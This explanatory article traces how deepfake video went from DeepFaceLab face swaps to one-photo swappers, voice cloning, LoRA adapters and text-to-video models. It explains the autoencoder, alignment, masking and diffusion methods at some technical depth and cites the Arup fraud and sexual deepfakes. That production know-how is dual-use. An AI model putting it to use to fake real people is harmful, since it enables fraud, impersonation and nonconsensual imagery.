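# Deepfake Video, the Skills Barrier to Synthetic Media, and the Comparison with Text Generation

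## What is a deepfake, and what is a skills barrier?

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", a kind of machine learning, with "fake", and dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user took it as his username.

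Definitions of "deepfake" vary in breadth. *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report by Paris and Donovan for the research institute Data & Society, limits the term to video in which machine learning blends or generates human bodies and faces. The European Union's AI Act also covers objects, places and events, provided the result would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2026), an AI-generated video of a politician's lookalike giving a speech is a deepfake, but an AI-generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because it has no potential to mislead. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, define a deepfake by its effect, requiring it to be plausible enough to create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". Most of the worry about fraud and politics concerns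 the narrower case of a real person shown doing or saying something invented.

Deepfakes are a kind of synthetic media, which is any video, image, audio or text that a generative model produces. A generative model is a machine-learning system that makes new material resembling the examples its developers gave it. Synthetic media includes the output of language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which is how the phrase "deepfakes for text" could appear in 2019.

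A cheapfake is deceptive media made without machine learning. Paris and Donovan coined the term (as "cheap fakes") and listed the usual methods: Photoshop, lookalikes, real footage with a false label, and footage sped up or slowed down. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry gives the now-standard example, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that someone slowed in August 2020 to make her seem drunk. A video making the same claim had already gone viral in May 2019. Michigan Public (2021) called the doctored Pelosi footage a deepfake, "if only technically", but by the definitions here it was a cheapfake, since slowing a clip takes only an ordinary video editor and a minute or two.

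### Four ways to fake a person on video

The four main forms of deepfake differ in how much of a real recording they keep. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) sorts them by whether the maker manipulates the person's identity, the movement of the face, or the whole picture.

A face swap replaces the face of a person in a video with someone else's but keeps the rest of the footage, including the original head movements and expressions. In early 2021, three clips that appeared to show Tom Cruise drew more than 11 million views on TikTok. Chris Ume, a Belgian visual-effects artist, had made them by laying Cruise's face over that of an impersonator, Miles Fisher. Kahn (2021) interviewed Ume about the work in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos*. Face swaps were for a time so dominant that a British government paper, *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019), called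 the word "deepfake" synonymous with them.

A lip-sync fake takes real footage of a person and changes only the mouth to match new speech. In 2017, a research project called Synthesizing Obama did this to video of the former president, making him appear to speak the words of a separate audio track.

The third form needs only a still photograph of the person, which the software turns into a moving, talking face. *BabelFake* (2026), a test set for deepfake detectors, calls this portrait animation. In 2023, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a commercial service a single photo of himself and some cloned speech, and got back a video of himself lecturing on entrepreneurship.

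A fully generated clip can be made without a camera. The maker types a description, sometimes adding reference pictures, and a text-to-video model produces the scene. In February 2026 the Irish filmmaker Ruairí Robinson posted a clip, made with Seedance 2.0, of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that never took place. Gazis and colleagues describe the arrival of fully generated video as a move from "evidence tampering" to "event fabrication".

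Making the sound is a partly separate job from making the picture. Fisher imitated Cruise's voice himself, while Mollick used voice cloning, in which software generates speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. Some text-to-video models now produce the sound along with the picture.

### Neural networks, training, weights and GPUs

All four forms depend on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the colour and brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. After many layers the network produces other numbers, such as the pixels of a new picture. During training, a program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the one it should have produced, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error.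 It repeats this an enormous number of times. The work suits a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip first designed to draw video-game images, because it performs thousands of multiplications at once. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the file, which makes theirs an open-weight model, while others keep it on their own computers and answer requests over the internet, as a hosted service.

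### What a fake costs

Making a fake takes some skill, source material, computing power, time and money. The skills barrier is only the first of these, the expertise a person needs. The five are easy to confuse because for years a convincing fake video required a lot of each. The Cruise clips and Mollick's animated photograph show how much the requirements can differ. Ume gave Kahn his figures for the Cruise clips. Mollick described his steps in *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*, published in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and the radio station WHYY covered the result in *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*.

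| | Cruise face swap, 2021 (Kahn) | Mollick's animated photo, 2023 (One Useful Thing, WHYY) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A trained visual-effects artist and an actor who could imitate Cruise | Uploading a photo and a voice sample |
| Source material | 18,000 to 19,000 images of Cruise | One photo and 60 seconds of audio |
| Computing power | Powerful graphics hardware | The hosted service's own machines |
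| Time | About two months of training, then two to three days per clip and 24 hours of touch-up | About eight minutes |
| Money | Free software; hardware and labour extra | A few dollars, including $5.99 a month for the animation service |

Some of these requirements can substitute for one another. Mollick paid for a subscription to a model that someone else had already trained, so a little money replaced a great deal of computing and waiting. Others had no substitute, at least in 2021. Ume told Kahn that he could not have made such a realistic fake of someone with far fewer public pictures, because the software would not have had enough angles and expressions to work from. Obscure people therefore had some protection, even against an expert.

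The Cruise clips relied on the skill of both Ume, who worked on the software, and Fisher, who did the impression. Ume went through each clip frame by frame, using conventional editing tools to fix misaligned eyes, glances at the wrong angle and hair that changed between frames. He said the clips would have been impossible without Fisher, who already looked like Cruise and had his voice and mannerisms. At some moments the viewer sees Fisher's own face. A better face-swapping program would have saved Ume some time, but the clips would still have needed Fisher's impression.

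### Two thresholds

Making a convincing deepfake takes much more skill than making one at all. Confusing these two levels of skill accounts for a good deal of the alarm about deepfakes and some of the complacency.

DeepFaceLab, the program Ume used, was free to download, so the barrier to making a crude face swap was already low in 2021. Such videos were plentiful. The barrier to making a convincing one had hardly changed, which is what Ume meant when he told Kahn, "Normal consumers cannot do what I did."

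Mollick's experiment two years later lowered the first threshold to almost nothing. His eight-minute video was not as good as Ume's, though, so the table's two columns describe videos of different quality. WHYY found the delivery stiff and the mouth movements a little strange. Mollick thought his cloned voice was solid, including the breaths and pauses, but wrote that it "(hopefully) won't fool anyone yet". Anyone who knew him would probably have noticed something wrong.

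WHYY also pointed out that someone who did not know him might well have missed it, so the second threshold is hard to measure. Whether a fake convinces depends on who is watching, how closely, on what size of screen, and what they expected to see. A clip that would not fool the subject's family may still convince a stranger scrolling on a phone.

Both thresholds have dropped since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks of AI, many tools for making synthetic media are now free or cheap and "require no technical expertise", which concerns the first threshold. The report also cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80 per cent of the time, so cheap tools now get well past the second threshold, at least for voices.

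The skills barrier is easier to misjudge for video, and Robinson's fight scene is a good example. He said that it came from a "2 line prompt", which would mean that a sentence or two is now enough to produce something close to a Hollywood fight. Kotaku questioned the claim, and Redmond (2026), citing the software developer Aron Peterson, denied in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham* that two typed lines were all it took. The clip is impressive either way, but if Robinson, a professional filmmaker, brought more to the job than the prompt, his result is poor evidence of what a beginner would get from the same model.

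### The rest of a deception

To succeed, even a perfect fake has to reach its intended audience in a setting where they have reason to believe it, and at a time when believing it will change what they do. In January 2024 fraudsters took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup using a video conference with AI-generated participants, a case that *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) uses to illustrate deepfake fraud. The setting was a large part of why the fraud worked, because an instruction to pay does not look odd on a work call among apparent colleagues. The same faces in a clip on social media would not have led anyone to transfer money. Timing can matter as much as setting. A fake video of a candidate withdrawing could cost votes while the polls are open, but not after they close.

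The Cruise clips, by contrast, were convincing and had an enormous audience, but they came from an account called @deeptomcruise and showed the actor doing things like practising his golf swing. Nobody had to make a decision based on them. European law makes some allowance for this, because the European Commission's test for a deepfake considers the context and what the foreseeable audience expects. AI-generated scenery in an ordinary film will therefore usually not count as a deepfake, though the test does not require an intent to deceive.

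It is uncertain how much these other steps limit the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people as likely limits on the effect of AI-generated content, but the support it cites comes from theory and simulations.

Experts warned that deepfakes would flood the 2020 American election campaign, but this largely didn't happen. Michigan Public gave two explanations. Deepfakes took time and some technical ability, and liars didn't need them because plain falsehoods, crude edits and memes were working well enough. If the skill required was what limited deepfakes, tools that remove the need for it should make them much more common. But easier video might change little if the simpler methods were already good enough.

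Written deception has never had a comparable skills barrier. Anyone who can write can write a lie, without footage, a GPU or two months of training. If skill once held back fake video, removing that barrier might make video the larger change in how people deceive, because text had no such barrier to lose. Or it might only make video as accessible a means of deception as text has always been, in which case the comparison would depend on cost, scale, and whether people believe what they see more readily than what they read.

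## What did it take to make a face-swapped video between 2017 and 2020?

Nearly all the free face-swapping programs of 2017 to 2020 worked the same way. The user trained a neural network on hundreds or thousands of pictures of two people, ran it to redraw one person's face with the other's expression, and pasted the result into a video frame by frame. The redrawing was automatic, but the user had to choose and clean the pictures beforehand and repair the frames afterwards, and these steps required most of the skill.

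### From a Reddit forum to DeepFaceLab

The method became public through pornography. According to Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, a Reddit forum opened on 2 November 2017 for videos that used AI to put the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot onto existing clips. It soon had several thousand visitors, many of whom made their own videos. The code appeared the same year on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

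In mid-January 2018, members of the deepfake forums released FakeApp, an easier-to-use program for running the algorithm, and users made their own clips "with varying success", according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018) reported that people with no programming experience could use it. The developer hoped eventually to reduce the process to one button and provide a public library of ready-trained faces. FakeApp was still far from that, and Dazed's *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting* reported that one brief clip took eight to 12 hours of processing.

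Reddit closed the forum in 2018, but the code was already circulating. Volunteers developed it into two programs, faceswap and DeepFaceLab. Martin Anderson, in *The Limited Future Of Deepfakes*, describes both as forks (modified copies) of the 2017 code, which nobody maintained any longer. Faceswap had windows and menus, while DeepFaceLab was a series of scripts that the user ran in order. DeepFaceLab had strict rules about file names, and starting a new project could erase the last one, but visual-effects professionals mostly chose it.

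DeepFaceLab's developer and a group of its users, including Chris Ume, the effects artist behind the Tom Cruise clips, described how the program worked in *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020). They compared it to a "point-and-shoot camera" for anyone who kept to the recommended settings. In their test on 500 videos from a standard research collection, it matched the original head position much better than the 2017 program, with an average error of 1.12 against 4.75, and scored slightly better on likeness. However, an older automatic method beat it on facial expression, and Petrov and colleagues thought the makers of the comparison videos had trained their models inadequately. The test also measured geometry and resemblance, not whether a viewer would believe the clip.

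Three researchers at University College London tried the software as beginners at about the same time and judged it less favorably. Gerardi, Walters and James (2020), in *Cyber-security implications of deepfakes*, tried to put the face of Matt Lewis, technical director of the security company NCC Group, onto Daniel Craig in a scene from *Casino Royale*. They used ordinary desktop computers and a more powerful graphics card, and recorded what went wrong. Their results were technically impressive but unlikely to fool anyone without further editing. They attributed this, in order of importance, to human error, too little computing power, and the limits of the software.

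### Choosing two people and collecting their pictures

In this section, A is the person in the original video, and B is the person whose face replaces A's. In the Cruise clips, A was the impersonator, Miles Fisher, and B was Cruise.

The program needed pictures of both people, in practice frames from video. It did not need matched pairs, so nobody had to find B pulling the same face as A. Estimates of how many pictures were enough vary a lot, from Gerardi and colleagues' minimum of a couple of hundred of each person to Martin Anderson's average of 5,000 to 10,000. DeepFaceLab could handle about 100,000.

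The variety of the pictures mattered as much as their number, because they had to cover the head angles, expressions and lighting that would come up in the video. When the University College London group put Nicolas Cage's face, taken from an interview, onto Kate Winslet's in *Titanic*, the result was an almost flat face laid over hers. The group blamed poor alignment and badly chosen pictures, and advised matching the angles of the two people. The network could fill in a few missing in-between angles, but not a large gap.

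Much of the judgement went into choosing the two people and the scene. Swaps worked best between people with similar heads. Glasses caused problems because the program treated the face as a flat mask, so the frames looked flat against the skin. Recordings of interviews and public speeches made excellent source material.

### Finding and aligning the faces

The software then went through every frame, detected each face, and marked its landmarks, points such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw. Faceswap used 68 of them. It then rotated, scaled and shifted each face so that the landmarks sat as close as possible to those of a standard template. If p_i is a landmark in the frame and q_i is the matching point on the template, the program looks for the scale s, rotation R and shift t that make this sum smallest:

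Σ ‖q_i − (s·R·p_i + t)‖²

The double bars stand for distance, so the sum adds up the squared distances between the moved landmarks and the template. After this step every face is upright, the same size and in the same place, so the network does not have to handle differences in head size or tilt. The program keeps s, R and t to undo the alignment later.

Software did most of this automatically but made many mistakes. In Martin Anderson's example, a swap that puts the singer Billie Eilish into a 1944 Judy Garland film, the program collected every face in Garland's crowd scenes. Such programs also picked up patterns and textures that resembled faces. Someone had to delete the other people's faces and the false matches, though sorting the results by similarity made this faster. The facial landmarks were often wrong on faces in profile. When two faces were close together, the program might attach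 one person's mouth to the other.

Users of faceswap could correct the landmarks by hand, frame by frame. When Gerardi and colleagues used DeepFaceLab, it did not let users move a single misplaced landmark, and its editor could not reach faces at the far left and right of a widescreen picture. They advised users to avoid such footage, but a beginner would learn of the problem only after choosing an unsuitable scene.

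The user also needed a mask, an outline that separates the face from the background and from anything in front of it, such as a hand. If the mask stopped too low, A's real eyebrows showed above B's, a well-known fault called the double eyebrow. DeepFaceLab later let users draw masks on a few frames and train a small network to mask the rest.

This checking was tedious, and Gerardi and colleagues ranked data preparation, together with the final editing, as the most time-consuming work after training. When people skipped the checks, errors carried over into every later step.

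### Training one encoder and two decoders

The method's main network is an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder, E, turns a picture x into a much shorter list of numbers, E(x), called the code. The decoder, D, turns the code back into a picture. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the encoder learns to keep what is most useful for rebuilding the face.

Face-swapping uses one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. During training, D_A rebuilds only pictures of A and D_B rebuilds only pictures of B. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is:

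L = average of d(x_A, D_A(E(x_A))) + average of d(x_B, D_B(E(x_B)))

Here x_A is a picture of A, x_B is a picture of B, and d measures how far a rebuilt picture is from the original. DeepFaceLab's default for d combines mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between matching pixels, with structural dissimilarity, which compares small patches for brightness, contrast and pattern. Petrov and colleagues combined them because structural dissimilarity gave a general face sooner and squared error gave a clearer one. The program could also count errors around the eyes more heavily than errors on the cheeks.

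The model can swap faces even though the loss has no term for swapping. D_A only ever draws A, so features of A that never change, such as the shape of the nose, can be stored in D_A's weights and left out of the code. The code must include whatever differs from picture to picture, chiefly the expression, the angle of the head and the lighting. Because the same encoder handles both people, it tends to encode these things in the same way for each, so A's smile gets a similar code to B's.

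To make the swap, the program takes a frame of A, encodes it, and gives the code to the wrong decoder:

D_B(E(x_A))

If x_A shows Fisher smiling with his head half turned, E(x_A) encodes the smile and the head angle. D_B can produce only Cruise's face, so it outputs Cruise with the same smile and head angle.

No photograph exists of Cruise with that exact expression at that moment, so training has no correct image to compare with the swapped face. The method depends on A's codes being similar to those D_B was trained on. If the user supplied no pictures of B looking up, D_B wasn't trained on codes for an upturned face, and the swap failed whenever A looked up. The shared encoder makes overlap between the two people's codes likely but doesn't guarantee it.

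DeepFaceLab called this plain arrangement "DF". DF carried over too little of the lighting in A's clip, so the program also offered "LIAE", which has a single decoder and separates the two people in the middle layers of the network. LIAE followed the shape of A's face more closely, while DF did not reshape B's features to fit A. DF's results looked more natural when the two people had similar heads, but it required pictures from every angle. Users had to choose between the two designs before training.

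Many news accounts, including Kahn's, attributed deepfakes to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. Gerardi and colleagues say that deepfake makers seldom used GANs, because they were unstable to train. DeepFaceLab offered a GAN as an option for sharpening details such as wrinkles once the main model was working.

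Training could take anywhere from hours to weeks, and a bad choice at the start was hard to correct. Too low a resolution, for example, might not be noticeable until the end. A higher resolution gave a sharper face but took longer and needed more memory on the graphics card. With a 4-gigabyte card, the University College London group's videos were still blurry after 200,000 rounds of training. With 12 gigabytes they were far better, and the group thought a motivated person could make a realistic fake of ordinary internet quality. In one of their tests, which put Jim Carrey's face into *The Shining*, a small face converted much better than a larger one in the same frame.

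The models had dozens of settings. Gerardi and colleagues found little proper documentation and relied on other users' comments, which they considered unreliable. Changing a setting could waste days, and a combination that worked for one pair of faces might fail for another. The user also had to decide when to stop training. The loss usually fell as training went on, but a low loss did not guarantee a convincing face, so the user had to look at previews and make test swaps. Eyes and teeth were the last features to look right.

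### Putting the face back into the video

For each frame of the original, the program encoded A's face, drew B's with D_B, and reversed the alignment so that the new face matched the size and angle of A's. It then used the mask to cut out the new face and place it over A's.

At this point the colours were usually wrong, because the pictures of B were taken in different lighting. DeepFaceLab had several ways to correct this. One, Reinhard colour transfer, shifts and stretches the new face's colours until their average and spread match those of the face underneath. This can still leave the light in the wrong place. In one of the University College London group's frames, the light fell on the left side of the face, but the program darkened that side.

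The program then had to hide the edge of the new face. Poisson blending preserves the differences between neighboring pixels inside the face but adjusts its overall levels so that the border matches the surrounding skin. This failed when the mask was bad. In another frame, the mask included a patch of B's hair, which left a dark corner on the forehead. Finally, a separate network sharpened the face, since swapped faces tended to come out too smooth, without moles or wrinkles.

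A user could apply one group of settings to the whole video or adjust them frame by frame, which gave better results but took much longer. Gerardi and colleagues saw an awkward contradiction in this, because deepfakes appealed to people by sparing them from editing every frame. Many experienced users had gone back to professional editing software and used the deepfake program only to generate the face. Gerardi and colleagues concluded that, "in the vast majority of cases", an automatic process could not produce a realistic video with no human involved.

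### Adding a voice

A face swap doesn't change the soundtrack, so a fake of someone speaking needed a separate voice, usually from a person imitating the speaker. The actor and director Jordan Peele imitated Barack Obama for a 2018 video warning about fake news, which his production company made with FakeApp and the effects program Adobe After Effects, according to The Verge's *Watch Jordan Peele use AI to make Barack Obama deliver a PSA* (2018).

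Synthetic voices were not yet easy to make. In *Why We Made This Deepfake*, Panetta and Burgund describe a film in which President Nixon mourns astronauts who have died on the Moon. An actor performed the lines, and software converted the actor's speech into a synthetic version of Nixon's voice.

### Three newsrooms try it

Several journalists tried to find out how far a newcomer could get. The New York Times tried FakeApp in March 2018 with help from technical experts, so its experiment did not show what a reader could do alone. The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists and runs a fact-checking network, made an attempt in June 2018. Its staff wrote in *The problem with deepfakes* (2019) that "we failed miserably" and that extracting the photos alone still took several days and a lot of server space.

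The most detailed figures come from Ars Technica's trial in December 2019. Its reporter, Timothy B. Lee, put the face of Data, the android from *Star Trek*, onto Mark Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. According to Daily Dot (2019), he gathered hours of video, cut it down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg, and ran it through the faceswap software. After deleting the poor pictures, he had 2,598 of Data and 2,224 of Zuckerberg. He rented a remote computer with four graphics cards, each with 16 gigabytes of memory, and trained the network for a week. The rental cost $552, a little over $3 an hour, and the whole project took two weeks.

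Daily Dot called the result of Lee's first attempt "far from convincing", although he had better hardware than most hobbyists. But his four cards may have helped less than their combined memory suggests. Martin Anderson reports that, according to Faceswap's developers, extra cards only let the program process more pictures at once, and processing too many at once made it worse at learning details.

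Lee's experience doesn't clearly separate skill from time. Ume trained his Cruise model for about two months, so another few weeks might have improved Lee's video too. But Lee lacked the experience to know how many weeks to allow, or whether a different model would have produced a better result in that time. Three newsrooms are also a tiny sample. More systematic trials came only later, in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), where 23.1 per cent of participants succeeded with tools they chose themselves and 58.6 per cent with tools the researchers had picked.

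### What Ume and Fisher added

Ume, a trained effects artist who had been making deepfakes since the technique was new, made the Tom Cruise clips of early 2021 with free software and the same basic method as Lee's video. Accounts of how long they took differ. Michigan Public relayed a figure of weeks per clip. fxguide's *Fake Tom Cruise*, written for the effects industry, gives 15 to 20 hours of work per clip and a training time of "2 to 3 days at least" for a new subject, both well below the figures Ume gave Kahn. The shorter training time may refer to adapting an existing model, which would fit Kahn's account. By any of these figures, a clip took a skilled person at least a couple of working days once the model was ready.

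According to the fxguide article, Ume used another free program to sort his pictures and prepare masks, then assembled each shot in After Effects, where he patched skin and experimented with changing hair colour. He increased the resolution only after combining the face with the rest of the picture, because he thought a mismatch in sharpness often revealed a fake.

Ume also worked around faults in the model. When Fisher leaned towards the phone he was filming on, the lens made his chin look narrower. Footage of the real Cruise rarely includes such shots, so the model drew a jaw of the wrong width. Ume had to notice this himself, and he compensated by using more of Fisher's own jaw.

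Ume's speciality was the mouth. Hany Farid, a video forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the mouth in the clips was the actor's own, but it was almost always generated. Ume refused to tell Kahn how he did it. Some of the skill behind the best deepfakes was therefore private, and a small circle of well-known makers shared some of the rest with one another.

Fisher contributed more than his looks and his impression. He understood what the software could handle, which saved Ume a great deal of repair work. Ume explained the software's limits and invited him to push them, and Fisher then filmed himself on an iPhone without a fixed script. In the clips he pulls a jumper over his head and puts on and takes off hats and glasses, all of which people were usually advised to avoid. Only one clip needed reshooting, because Fisher had come too close to the camera and kept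 turning and dropping out of frame.

"Even after all that work, you can still see a few glitches," Ume said in VICE's *Here's How Those Surreal Tom Cruise Deepfake Videos Were Made*. In the clips, Martin Anderson found an unnaturally smooth strip between the forehead and hairline, a jawline that broke up, and a mask that failed as sunglasses came off. He attributed these flaws to limits that no user could overcome.

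Film studios had far more money but ran into the same limits. The effects company Framestore used deepfake software for a few seconds of a younger Bill Nighy in *Pokémon Detective Pikachu* (2019), and the result still needed fixes. Scott Stokdyk, an Oscar-winning effects supervisor, told Martin Anderson that deepfakes could not reach full quality on every shot, and that the existing method offered no way to get from 90 per cent to 100. Dan Ring, head of research at the effects software company Foundry, said that adding graphics cards led to new bottlenecks as the pictures and models grew.

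Better versions of the shared-encoder method would have helped professionals with these problems, but beginners would still have had to do the sorting and masking and judge the previews. An app could remove that work only if it didn't need to train a new model for each pair of faces. One such app, Zao, had already appeared in China. Fortune (2019) reported that it could put a user's face into a film or television scene within seconds, in one user's case from a single picture.

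## What removed the need for those skills?

Users once had to train a network for every new pair of faces. With newer tools, a company or research group trains one network on pictures, videos or recordings of a very large number of people, and the user supplies only material about one person, such as a photograph, a few seconds of speech or a written description.

### Swapping a face from one photograph

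The shared-encoder method stored B's face in the weights of a decoder, so each new B needed a new decoder. (As before, A is the person in the original video, and B is the person whose face replaces A's.) A one-photo face swapper takes B's identity as an input instead. It relies on a face-recognition network, the kind of software that unlocks phones, which turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Its developers train it so that two photos of one person give nearly the same list in any lighting, while photos of different people give different lists. This list is the identity vector. The swap is then:

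y = G(x_A, R(p_B))

Here x_A is a frame of the original video, p_B is a photograph of B, R is the recognition network, G is the swapping network and y is the finished frame.

The loss for training G has two competing parts. One part is 1 − cos(R(y), R(p_B)), where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and smaller if they diverge. This pushes the output to look like B. The other part penalises changes to A's expression, head angle and background. In some rounds the developers use a photo and a frame of the same person, so the correct output is the original frame, whereas the older method never had a correct output for a swap.

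After training on enough different people, G can usually draw a face from the vector of someone who was not in its training data. The user no longer has to gather, sort and clean up thousands of pictures, choose a network design, or decide when to stop training. The software still has to find and align the faces.

Dehghani and Saberi (2025), in *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content*, write that one photograph or a short video of the target is now enough to make a deepfake. They list Roop-unleashed among the programs with ready-trained models that people with limited technical skill can use. They also include DeepFaceLab and FakeApp, although beginners struggled a lot with both.

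A single photograph does limit the result. It might not show the person's teeth or profile, so the network fills in plausible ones. The swap also covers only the face, so the hair, build and most of the head remain A's. Finding an A who resembles B still helps, as it did when Ume cast Fisher as Cruise.

### A typed script instead of a performance

A face swap needs footage of somebody acting. Lip-sync software removes that requirement by matching a person's mouth movements to any speech. Its developers take ordinary videos of people talking, hide the lower half of each face, and train a network to restore it from the soundtrack and another picture of the same person. The original video shows how the mouth should look in every frame. Wav2Lip, a free program from 2020, worked roughly this way and could handle speakers it had not been trained on.

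Avatar services combined lip-syncing with a synthetic voice and let users control both by typing. When a reporter tried HeyGen in 2023 for Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake*, she sent a two-minute phone video of herself and a second video giving her consent. She could then type a script and receive a video of herself reading it, in one case in under five minutes. Setting up the avatar cost $199, and each minute of video cost around $3. Friends and family found the avatar convincing, or "convincing and creepy". Creating it took a couple of attempts because her gaze was off in one recording, and she had to respell her name as "Eena Freed" to make the avatar pronounce it properly.

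*You can now create deepfake videos* describes how Arzheimer, a political scientist, tried the same service with just over two minutes of webcam footage. He had a plausible video of himself in under 15 minutes, although he kept his glasses on and didn't read the advice on pronunciation. The voice was slightly robotic, and the avatar seemed to jump towards the camera at one point and smiled much more than he does, but he thought it would pass on a small screen. The video fell short of Ume's standard, but making it required no practice.

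By 2026, office software could generate video of its users. Google announced in *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) that users of Google Vids, its workplace video editor, could place a likeness of themselves in generated scenes. In *Gemini Omni*, from Lenny's Newsletter, the host scanned her face with her phone and had a one-minute promotional video about 15 minutes later.

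### Cloning a voice from seconds of speech

The Nixon film relied on voice conversion, which makes an actor sound like someone else but keeps the actor's timing and emotion, so the actor still has to perform well.

Voice cloning from text removes the need for a performer. It works much like the identity vector for faces. Developers train a speech model on recordings of many thousands of speakers, and it learns to separate what someone is saying from how that person sounds. Given a short sample of a new speaker, it reads any typed text in a similar voice. The user doesn't need to record hours of clean speech or train a model.

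According to *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026), a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing voice clone, with natural rhythm, pauses and breathing noise. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, gives this as his expert judgement and describes no experiment, but it fits the finding that listeners usually mistake cloned voices for the real ones. A few seconds may not reveal how the speaker sounds when angry or tired, and someone who wants to fool the speaker's colleagues still has to know what wording the speaker uses with them.

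### Teaching a model one person's likeness

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that lets a large image model reproduce one new thing, such as a particular person's face. Adapters are useful because a single photograph is often too little for a close likeness, and training a whole network is far more than the task needs. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers first developed for language models.

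A large model consists mostly of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

(B and A are the customary letters and don't refer to the two people in a face swap.) Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so each has 65,536 weights. Training adjusts only these 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as W has.

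This saving comes with the restriction that every row of BA has to be a mixture of the 16 rows of A. That is usually enough for a likeness, because the original model can already draw faces, skin, clothes and light, and the correction only has to steer it towards one face. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when training begins.

In practice a few dozen pictures can be enough, whereas DeepFaceLab users collected thousands, and the training runs on a home graphics card. The user still needs some judgement, because if the pictures are too similar or training goes on too long, the model starts to reproduce the photos' backgrounds and poses along with the face.

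However, only one person has to get this right. The finished adapter is a small file, and anyone who downloads it can type a description and get new pictures of the same person, which has made adapters a common tool for sexual deepfakes. The pictures can also be the starting point for a video. Face-swapping had spread in much the same way, through shared programs, but each user then had to make a separate model or find someone else's.

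### Generating the whole scene

Text-to-video models removed the remaining steps and the need for any original footage. Most of them use diffusion. *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (Sar, Roy and colleagues, 2025) explains diffusion as learning to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to a picture until only noise is left.

During training, a program takes a real video x and mixes it with noise:

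x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here ε is random static, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the video remains. If a is 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 parts video to about 0.44 parts noise, and a viewer could still make out the scene. If a is 0.01, it is 0.1 parts video to 0.995 parts noise, which looks like an untuned television. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared difference between its estimate and ε. The program repeats this for a huge number of captioned videos at every level of noise.

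To make a new clip, the program starts with pure static and a user's description. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. Early rounds settle the layout and main movements, and later ones add details such as skin texture. The description affects every round, because the network has learned to clean up the same static differently for "a man at a lectern" and "a dog on a beach".

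Video models usually remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so the face in the last frame depends on the face in the first. Older face swappers redrew each frame separately, which was one cause of flicker. Lyu credits this kind of consistency with eliminating the warping around the eyes and jaw that used to expose fakes. Models with sound can generate the audio in the same process, which matches the lips to the words.

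A user can also supply a reference image. The software turns the image into numbers and feeds them to the network at each round, along with the description, so that the static resolves into something that resembles the image. The image can serve as the opening frame, which the model then animates, or show a person whom the model should place in a different scene. According to Google's developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, developers can also supply a first and a last frame and have the model fill in the movement between them. Lyu says that current models separate identity from motion, so they can give the same movement to different people or different movements to the same person.

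The details differ between products, and companies publish few of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Diffusion models can use transformers too, so the description is not enough to determine how Omni makes its pictures.

A fully generated clip has no pasted face, so the maker does not have to draw a mask, blend edges or correct mismatched colour. The maker also does not need an impersonator or a suitable piece of film. The model's output replaces Fisher's work and much of Ume's, though the maker has less control over the result.

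### From Sora 2 and Veo 3 to the models of late 2026

Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 brought this to the general public in 2025. Both generated speech and sound effects together with the picture. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September along with an app. The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reported that one line of text was enough to generate a realistic scene of up to 25 seconds with sound, and that more than a million people downloaded the app in five days.

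The same article described a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that were circulating at the time. It got news-style videos that it judged convincing for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The videos often featured invented news anchors, which are easier to produce than imitations of a particular person, so the test is better evidence about making false news footage than about faking someone viewers know.

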